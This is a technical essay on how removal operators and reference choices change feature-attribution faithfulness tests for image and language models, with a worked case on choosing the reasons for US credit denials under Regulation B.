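Zero ablation might sometimes be right. In the network that counts x's, a circuit without the connection for positions would behave perfectly under resampling and badly under zero ablation. The low score would count as a mistake by Geng and colleagues' measure, even though the network needs the positions. So the 53.4% for Greater-Than doesn't prove that zero ablation picks the wrong mechanism more than half the time.

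The objection doesn't affect the error rates for resample ablation, where both scores replace activations the same way. The scores differ only in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. But most of these errors involve small differences in behaviour.

The benchmark models provide better evidence against zero ablation because their mechanisms are known independently of any resampling. In one model, Geng and colleagues made 30 circuits by replacing three quarters of the connections in the known mechanism with others. Zero ablation gave all 30 a higher faithfulness score than the known mechanism.

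## Testing whether an explanation survives a change of operator

One way to test an explanation is to remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the model's score falls. This test also requires a removal operator, and an explanation made with the same operator has an advantage. On text, Input Marginalization and deletion each had an advantage when the test removed features the same way.

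Even for a linear model, the removal method can change which explanations score best on a test. Take f(a, b) = 3a + b at the input (1, 5), which scores 8. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so explanations that rank b first do better when the test uses zeros. If the test instead adds noise of the same size to each feature, the noise in a moves the score three times as far as the noise in b, and explanations that rank a first do better. *Back to the Baseline* derives a general version of this result for linear models. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE do best on a deletion test that sets removed features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, do best when the test adds uniform noise.

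*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much an explanation gains on an image classifier when the test uses the same removal operator. The study computed Shapley values with four ways of filling removed patches, then ran a removal test with each of the four. The explanation with the matching operator scored highest in three tests and fell 0.0015 short of the top score in the fourth, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and the maximum is 1. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and those computed with an average colour scored 0.40. The best method of any other kind scored only 0.35, so a matching operator can change the order of methods with close scores but does not always determine the ranking.

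### Removing the top features or keeping them

Two common tests start from a set R of top-ranked features, often called a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for text:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when we remove R, the set of features the explanation marks as important. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when we keep only R. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing important features should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should preserve most of it.

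Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has both, and the explanation names only her home. Keeping only the home leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. Removing only the home also leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. If the model instead requires both a home and a guarantor, both measures become 1, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness. Both tests are valid, because sufficiency measures whether the home is enough for a score of 1 and comprehensiveness measures whether it is necessary.

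A deletion curve doesn't require choosing the size of R. The test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the score after each removal. A smaller area under the curve is better. With zeros as the replacement, removing b first lowers the score of the linear model above from 8 to 3 to 0, while removing a first lowers it from 8 to 5 to 0. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. Some tests instead delete the lowest-ranked features first, and then the score should stay high for as long as possible.

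Removing the highest-ranked pixels first can favor a different attribution map than removing the lowest-ranked first, and for good reasons. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) compares two maps for a picture of a ship. One marks some pixels in every part of the picture, and the other marks whole regions, such as the ship's outline. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first makes the second map look better, because only its ranking destroys the outline. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first makes the first map look better, because its ranking removes no complete region, while the second map's ranking removes the entire sky.

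### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write such tests in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here e is the explanation and ν is the rule that generates the comparisons. Each comparison, ω, pairs the factual input with one altered input. The assessment, ℓ, measures how well the model's scores for those two inputs fit the explanation. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

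Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with R removed, and assesses it by the drop in the score. A deletion test can use the same assessment and differ only in its comparisons, which remove sets of increasing size. The removal operator is part of ν, so changing it changes the comparisons but not the other two parts.

Shanklin and colleagues recast eight published tests this way and show that tests can rank attributions in opposite orders even when they use the same operator. In their example, four yes-or-no features all equal 1, the score is 20, and removing a feature sets that feature to 0. The table compares three attributions for this input. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in the score when only that feature is removed.

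| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test gives a different best result. The first row gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but features 1 and 2 score only 1 when the other two are missing, so they are a poor rationale by sufficiency. Features 3 and 4 rank highest on comprehensiveness because removing them leaves only features 1 and 2.

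Shanklin and colleagues built this model to prove that reversals are possible, so it isn't evidence of how common they are. They argue more broadly that an explanation can't be accurate until someone decides how to interpret it. A list of features might mean that the model needs them, or that they are enough on their own. In their view, most disagreement between tests comes from leaving the interpretation open rather than from measuring badly, and the remedy is to justify one interpretation for the use at hand, as they do for credit denials. They allow that two choices of reference may correspond to different questions, or may be imperfect ways of answering the same one.

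### Steadier rankings for images

Researchers who benchmark image explanations found unstable rankings well before this. In one comparison by Blücher and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods when patches from other training images filled the removed regions, and last when a diffusion model filled them.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, traced part of the instability to the shape of the removed area. Suppose a classifier must predict whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good explanation highlights the object. Painting those pixels one colour leaves a visible patch in the same place. A classifier retrained on such images can use the patch's position to predict the answer, so its accuracy hardly falls and the good explanation scores poorly. To measure how much the shapes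 reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD, makes the removed area harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for those directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting rankings of eight attribution methods.

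| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | ROAD's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Top-first and bottom-first removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top-first and bottom-first removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now makes little difference to the ranking, ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds. But the agreement results only compare removal orders, and tests with and without retraining, so they don't show that another realistic infill would give the same ranking. Filling in pixels with averages of their neighbours also keeps coarse shapes and colours, much as blur does.

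Blücher and colleagues ranked the same attribution methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling in removed features with four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the top features first gave 17 different rankings across the set-ups, and removing the bottom features first gave 23.

They explain much of this by how fast the score falls when patches disappear in random order. Call the area under that random curve r. With a harsh operator, r might be 0.2. A perfect explanation can then beat random by at most 0.2 when its top features go first, but by up to 0.8 when they go last. With a gentle operator the limits swap. Each one-sided test is therefore nearly blind for some operators. Their solution is to add the two gains, so that r cancels:

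$$(r - A_{\text{top first}}) + (A_{\text{bottom first}} - r) = A_{\text{bottom first}} - A_{\text{top first}}$$

A is the area under each curve. This measure, the symmetric relevance gain, reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. One attribution method's result had a variance of 0.0005 across the 40 set-ups, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided tests.

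*Back to the Baseline* later tested the measure with more attribution methods and more replacements, and found that it did not fully remove the dependence on the operator. If a user needs to know whether the top features are necessary, combining the two orders can also hide the answer, because it averages in a test of whether the bottom features are irrelevant.

### Random words as a control

A drop in the model's score after removing the top-ranked tokens is weak evidence that those tokens matter if removing random tokens would lower it just as much. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each set of top-ranked tokens with 50 random sets of the same size, and repeats the comparison with a second operator.

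The study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of short film-review sentences, classifying the sentiment of full-length reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of news articles. Each task used 500 texts, and the top 20% of tokens were selected by either the model's attention weights or its gradient.

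Their test keeps the chosen tokens and alters the rest, so it is a form of sufficiency. Deletion drops the other tokens. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. The result is the share of the original signal that survives:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{f(x_R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

The empty-set symbol stands for an empty prompt. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty prompt 0.50, leaving a signal of 0.28 to preserve. The explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72 and so retains 0.22 of the 0.28, or 79%. Infilling them instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and retains 39%.

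The explanation beats 92% of the 50 random sets under deletion and 68% under infill. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near random, and anything lower worse than random. They label the infill result weakly faithful, but 68% is faithful by their thresholds. In this example, changing the operator therefore halves the retained signal, but the explanation still counts as faithful.

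On whole datasets the verdict sometimes does change. These are the win rates for attention, in per cent, with deletion first and infill second:

| Model | Short reviews | Long reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
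| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In 5 of the 28 cases, switching operators moves the win rate across 55%, the threshold for some evidence of faithfulness. The largest gap is 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention looks excellent under deletion and worse than random under infill. Most gaps are much smaller, and the median difference between deletion and infill on the three tasks with short texts is 1.7 points. The smallest of the five changes, LFM2's drop of 5.9 points on news topics, may be partly noise, since some of the paper's 95% intervals extend about 5 points either way.

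Deletion tends to give higher win rates on short texts, but on long reviews infill gives higher win rates for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while infill keeps its length. This explanation fits the two Llama models, whose win rates rise by more than 20 points with infill, but it is weak as a general rule because deletion still gives higher win rates for three models.

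Some explanations also do worse than chance when compared with the random sets. Under deletion, this was true of 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, and 14 of those 18 used the gradient. In one sentence full of praise, the gradient picked "a" and did worse than every random set. But 6 of the 18 combinations had win rates between 47% and 50%, which are hard to distinguish from guessing.

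Without this control, a test can greatly overrate an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the written reasoning of larger models by removing some of its steps, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. Raw scores and win rates led to different verdicts in 53 of them, and in 49 of those the raw score was more favourable. In one case the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost any steps ruined the answer, yet the chosen steps beat only 19% of random selections.

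Comparing an explanation with a random control doesn't correct for a bad removal operator. On 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% under deletion, but 12.9% when an unknown-word token replaced the other tokens and 13.4% when a padding token did. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking produces degenerate outputs in this kind of model. Degenerate outputs can't fully explain the low win rates, because the random sets are masked in the same way, and damage alone should push the win rate towards 50%. Many masked texts may have received identical scores, which would lower the win rate because it counts a tie as a loss.

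### What agreement between operators can show

When two operators give the same result, that agreement is better evidence than either result alone, because it is less likely to come from a quirk of one operator. For Qwen on sentence pairs, attention beat about 77% of random sets under both deletion and infill, even though deletion shortens the text and infill puts unrelated words in it.

The two operators can still share a flaw. Neither "gorgeous seductive" nor "gorgeous a seductive an" is normal English, so a model could treat both as unfamiliar text. *Back to the Baseline* reports a similar problem with images. Insertion tests ranked attribution methods much more consistently across 11 replacements than deletion tests did, but on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training images. The stable ranking mostly reflected how quickly each method made the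 images familiar to the network.

Basu and Chakraborty tried to validate agreement between operators on cases where they knew the right verdict. In four sentences where the gradient method had selected a function word instead of the adjectives, the win rate was 0% under both operators. For the positive cases, they chose combinations such as Qwen's attention on long reviews, where both win rates were high. The positive cases are weak evidence, because the high win rates seem to be the main reason for calling those explanations faithful. A model with a planted shortcut would be a better check. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that adds known trigger words to the training data, confirms that the model relies on them, and then checks whether those words rank at the top.

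Agreement with human judgement is no substitute for testing an explanation with different operators either. On sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people marked as important.

F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) deals with unfamiliar inputs by fine-tuning the model on altered inputs before the test. Basu and Chakraborty object that an auditor needs to know about the model in use, an objection that also applies to Counterfactual Training. F-Fidelity also takes hours of fine-tuning per dataset, compared with minutes for ICE. Fine-tuning can still help explain a large gap between deletion and infill. If the gap disappears in the fine-tuned model, unfamiliar text probably caused at least part of it.

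Two conflicting results are not reliable bounds on the truth, though Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating them that way. In their own GPT-2 results on short reviews, deletion gave 60.6% and infill gave 52.4%, but the mask tokens gave about 13%. A third operator's result can therefore fall far outside the range of the first two. And if the operators correspond to different questions, there is no single true value to bound.

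### A procedure

These findings suggest the following order of steps for checking how much an explanation depends on the operator.

1. Fix the question. Write down the input, the output number, the features and the alternative, and decide whether the explanation claims that the features are needed, that they are enough, or that the scores predict the size of a change. For a language model, fix the prompt too. Five wordings of the same sentiment task moved the win rate of GPT-2's attention from 43% to 73%.

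2. Choose at least two operators that answer this question. For a comparison with typical applicants, these could be two separate samples of applicants. To measure the loss of a word's information, they could be deletion and neutral infill. If the question names a single counterfactual input, that input is the operator, and replacing it with another would change the question.

3. Compute the attributions with each operator, and test each set with every operator. Include one operator in the tests that produced none of the explanations, so that no explanation has the advantage of a match.

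4. Compare the signs and the top features before the sizes. Totals normally differ when the references have different scores, but a feature that switches from positive to negative, or drops out of the top five, changes what a reader would conclude.

5. Add random sets of the same size, altered in the same way. For images, match their shape as well. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated pixels contribute to the fall in the score as well as lost information, so scattered random pixels are an unfair control for a solid patch. With 50 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

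6. Look at some of the altered inputs, including one with everything removed. If the model is confident about an empty input, or the removed object is still recognisable, the operator has failed whatever the scores say.

7. Find out why any remaining results differ. Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then comparing their value functions and references, and then estimating the numerical error by rerunning each method with a larger budget.

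The earlier example of home ownership and district illustrates the last step. The district's marginal score is 0 and its conditional score is 0.2. More data or computation won't close this gap, because the two rules measure different things. Both scores belong in the report, each with a statement of what it measures. But the gap between 0.2 and 0.15 is a measurement error that came from misjudging how often home and district match, and better data should remove it.

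Sometimes two operators meant to answer the same question give different attributions even though the numerical error is small. Then at least one of them isn't working as intended, and step 6 is the best place to find out which. If step 6 doesn't identify it, the defensible result is the part of the explanation that both operators support, such as the sign of one feature's attribution.

### What to report

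Sarpong and Commey offer their ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It asks for at least one measure of faithfulness but not explicitly for the operator behind that measure. Their own sample report for an image classifier gives an insertion score of 0.74 without saying what image the insertion started from, although they warn elsewhere that such scores depend on it. A short list based on theirs, with that gap filled, would include:

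- the model, the input and the exact output number, such as a logit or a probability
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping, rescaling or cut-off used in the display
- the reference, or the source and number of reference rows
- the removal operator and the value function it defines
- the number of samples or integration steps, the random seed and the estimated error
- whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised
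- each test of faithfulness, with its own operator and the result for random sets of features
- the results under a second operator, and whether it answers the same question
- known weaknesses that apply, such as strongly correlated features

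## A worked case: the reasons for a credit denial

When a US lender turns down a credit application, it must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell her she can ask for them. The notice might list "length of credit history" and "recent inquiries", with no numbers. But to choose those reasons, a lender with a complex model needs to calculate how much each factor contributed, and the results depend on whom it compares her with.

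Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their records or correct errors in them.

### What Regulation B requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

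For credit scoring systems, the CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons. With both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The first uses the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example.

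These two benchmarks can give different answers. Suppose a lender awards points for four factors, with more points for lower risk, and requires 200 to pass. An applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 52 | 80 | 2 | 30 |
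| Use of credit limits | 45 | 65 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 44 | 60 | −6 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 41 | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 240 | 22 | 60 |

Her main problem is how much of her credit limits she uses if she is compared with people who just passed, but it is her payment history if she is compared with all applicants. Payment history hardly matters in the first comparison because people who just passed have nearly as poor a record. The CFPB accepts both benchmarks, though a notice with two reasons would name use of credit limits and recent inquiries under the first, and payment history and use of credit limits under the second.

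The shortfalls are also feature attributions. In a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, Baseline Shapley values averaged over the same comparison group have the same sizes as the shortfalls. Using a single profile with average feature values as the baseline may give different sizes, because the points for the group's average utilisation can differ from the average of the points its members get for utilisation.

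The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B of 22 April 2026 do not affect this choice. As the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains, the new rule removed the "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The amended commentary, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, took effect on 21 July 2026 and keeps both benchmarks in the same words. In 2025 the CFPB had also withdrawn its guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that this left the statute and the official interpretation unchanged.

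### The Wells Fargo procedure

In a neural network whose features interact, "use of credit limits" has no points of its own to compare with an average. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to choose reasons for such models. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the method. It has five steps:

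1. Express the model's output as the log odds of default, so a higher score is now worse.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Put closely related features into groups.
4. Divide the difference in log odds between the applicant and the reference among the groups, using Baseline Shapley values.
5. Name the groups with the largest values.

The demonstration uses a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. The network uses ten features and is constrained so that, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk. The lender declines anyone with a default probability above 25%. The reference is a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a default probability of 1.6%. The table gives the attributions for two declined applicants.

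| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% default probability | Applicant with 85.8% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The reasons given to the applicant at 29.4% would be the age of her credit and her inquiries, and those given to the applicant at 85.8% would be late payments and the age of his credit.

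Three of the ten features measure late payments. Without grouping, they score 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98 for the applicant at 85.8%, and the age of his credit scores 1.57, so three of the four reasons on a notice would have been about late payments. Grouping also avoids some unrealistic hybrids, such as someone with four overdue accounts who owes nothing on them. The grouped scores are not just sums of the separate ones, because switching related features together makes the calculation average over different hybrids. This is why the score for age of credit rises from 1.57 to 1.78.

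The reference has a larger effect on what the numbers mean. The approval cutoff, a default probability of 25%, corresponds to log odds of −1.10. The applicant's probability of 29.4% corresponds to −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The explanation, however, divides the whole 3.24-point gap between her and the reference, and 93% of that gap lies between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

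### The case for a reference near the boundary

Nair and colleagues consider references other than the 75th percentile. They say that lenders commonly use values at or near the maximum, suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable, and discuss the nearest point on the boundary between approval and denial. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference near that boundary is better suited to this setting.

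A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. The CFPB's example does this by using people who barely passed. If notices are meant to teach applicants where they fell short, a profile far above that standard is a poor guide, because it includes advantages that nobody needs in order to qualify.

The argument from purpose is convincing, but the argument from the regulation is weaker because the CFPB also gives an example that compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. That average may be well above the pass mark, as in the scorecard above. A lender that uses it follows the official interpretation just as closely.

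Nair and colleagues raise the practical objections that the lender has only an estimate of the boundary and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. They also warn that scores from models built from decision trees change in steps, so two almost identical applicants can differ by a whole step. This makes the reason for denying one of them hard to defend. The steps are usually small when a model combines many trees.

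A lender that accepts the argument still has to choose a point on the boundary. The nearest point depends on how the lender weighs a year of credit history against one fewer inquiry when measuring distance. If the lender counts only the features that an applicant can readily change, as Nair and colleagues suggest for some cases, the other features will get zero attribution, and the notice could leave out a principal reason. Averaging over real applicants who just passed avoids both problems, although the lender still has to decide how close to the boundary an applicant must be to count as having just passed.

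### When two factors matter only together

Choosing a good reference doesn't determine how to divide credit among factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. The table compares the Baseline Shapley values with the effect of correcting one factor (changing it to the reference's value).

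| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either credit history or utilisation would lower the log odds more than correcting either listed factor. If the applicant's log odds were 3.5 above the cutoff, correcting her utilisation would be enough for approval, but correcting her delinquency would not. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

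Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. Suppose the model instead adds 4 if either the credit history is short or utilisation is high, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the whole penalty in place, so both factors would get an attribution of zero and drop out of the ranking, although together they account for the largest penalty in her score.

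Baseline Shapley gives each factor 2 in this case as well, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

Under the CFPB's text, a lender can read "principal reasons" either as the factors with the largest shares of the score difference, which supports the Baseline Shapley ranking, or as the factors whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues say that a lender using the Shapley ranking for notices has to explain why the shares should decide which factors come first.

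In this example, the simplest solution is to name all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers useful. With more factors, the problem would return. A lender could then check whether any unnamed factor, changed alone, would lower the score more than a named one. This takes one model run per factor and catches the case where either correction works. To catch the case where both are necessary, the lender has to change factors in pairs, which takes 45 more runs with ten factors. If it finds such a pair, it can treat the two as a group. In both versions of the example, the group would get 4 and come first.

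### All near-passing applicants or only similar ones

Agus Sudjianto, one of Nair's co-authors, returned to the choice of reference in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), which used models that add up many small decision trees. The references were all real records of people who had narrowly passed the approval cutoff.

They compared drawing 50 references at random from this band with choosing the 50 people in it most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sort two people into the same final branch. They then averaged the Baseline Shapley values over the 50 references, treating related features as a group. For example, they grouped balance, credit limit and utilisation because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create an impossible record.

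In simulated credit data, switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. With the references held fixed, the fitted model and the true risk formula behind the simulation gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants. Models fitted with two other software libraries matched the original at least 94% of the time.

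One applicant shows how this happens. She has an account more than 90 days overdue and uses 53% of her credit limit.

| | Random near-passing references | Similar near-passing references |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any recorded delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Attribution to delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Attribution to age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
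| Total difference, including other groups | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references use as much of their credit as the applicant does but have fewer late payments, so delinquency comes first. The similar references all have late payments too but use much less of their credit, so revolving credit comes first. The total is almost the same in both columns. Sudjianto and Burakov chose her because her reasons changed the most, so she isn't typical.

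Her case also shows how a correct reason can mislead. The age of her credit file is the second-largest reason when she is compared with the random references, although her oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov designed the simulation so that, at high utilisation, younger files carry less risk. A notice that said "length of credit history" would accurately name a factor that counted against her. But Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say whether her history was too long or too short, and she would almost certainly think it was too short.

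Switching to similar references lowers the share of applicants whose leading reason is delinquency from 57% to 51%, and raises the share for revolving credit from 26% to 33%. A lender that monitored only these shares would miss most of the changes in individual applicants' leading reasons, because many of them cancel out.

The 32% probably overstates the effect of similarity itself. When an applicant's two largest factors are nearly equal, a second random sample of 50 people could also change which one ranks first, and the study doesn't report how often that happens. A lender can measure this by drawing two random samples for the same applicants.

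Model error also matters more for applicants who just miss the cutoff. For the hybrids in the simulation, the fitted log odds were typically wrong by about 0.25. This error is small compared with the average difference of 1.48 between declined applicants and their references, but larger than the 0.22 by which Nair's applicant at 29.4% missed approval. If the reference is at the cutoff, the order of the reasons for such an applicant may depend on the model's errors.

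There is less evidence from real data. Sudjianto and Burakov applied their method to 9,443 records from the HELOC credit dataset and set their own cutoff, which approved half of a reference sample. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of declined applicants, revolving credit for 32% and the age of the credit file for 20%. They don't report how often the leading reason changed between random and similar references, so the 32% figure for such changes applies only to the simulation.

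The HELOC data would also be a weak test of that question. Each applicant's 30 references came from a band of only 45 to 76 people, so a random set of 30 would share, on average, 39% to 67% of its members with the 30 most similar people. That overlap leaves less room for the reasons to differ.

### What the lender still has to decide

Regulation B specifies which decision the notice must explain. If an applicant is denied because of her credit score, the reasons must come from the score, even if a loan officer would have had other concerns. If she passes the score but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must name that fact, and no attribution is necessary. The lender also can't simply copy the "key factors" that came with a credit score, because the CFPB says these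 don't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons.

The purpose of the notice favours comparing the applicant with people who narrowly qualified. It is harder to decide whether to use all of them or only those most like her. Comparing her with similar people can show what distinguishes her from those in her position who got credit. But it also reduces the attribution to any problem she shares with them, as happened with the overdue account. If she and they all had a protected trait that the model penalised, the notice wouldn't mention it, which would defeat the notice's other purpose of discouraging discrimination.

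The whole band therefore seems the better default. It also most closely matches the CFPB's example of people who just passed, and a lender that follows the official commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability. It is less clear whether similar references give "substantially similar" results if they change the leading reason for a third of applicants. The CFPB doesn't define the phrase, and its two examples can give different results.

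The lender must also decide how to group the features, how to attribute interactions and how many reasons to give, and then word the reason for each group. A high score for revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should mention the balance, the limit or the utilisation. The applicant's limit was close to that of the similar references, but her balance was twice theirs, which suggests the notice should mention utilisation.

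The lender should make these choices before it sees any applicant's results, and apply them to everyone. Otherwise it could try several permitted references for each denial and send the notice with the most innocuous reasons. If the lender records the reference group, the feature groups and the rule for interactions, an examiner could rerun the calculation and check that it didn't choose among reasons this way.
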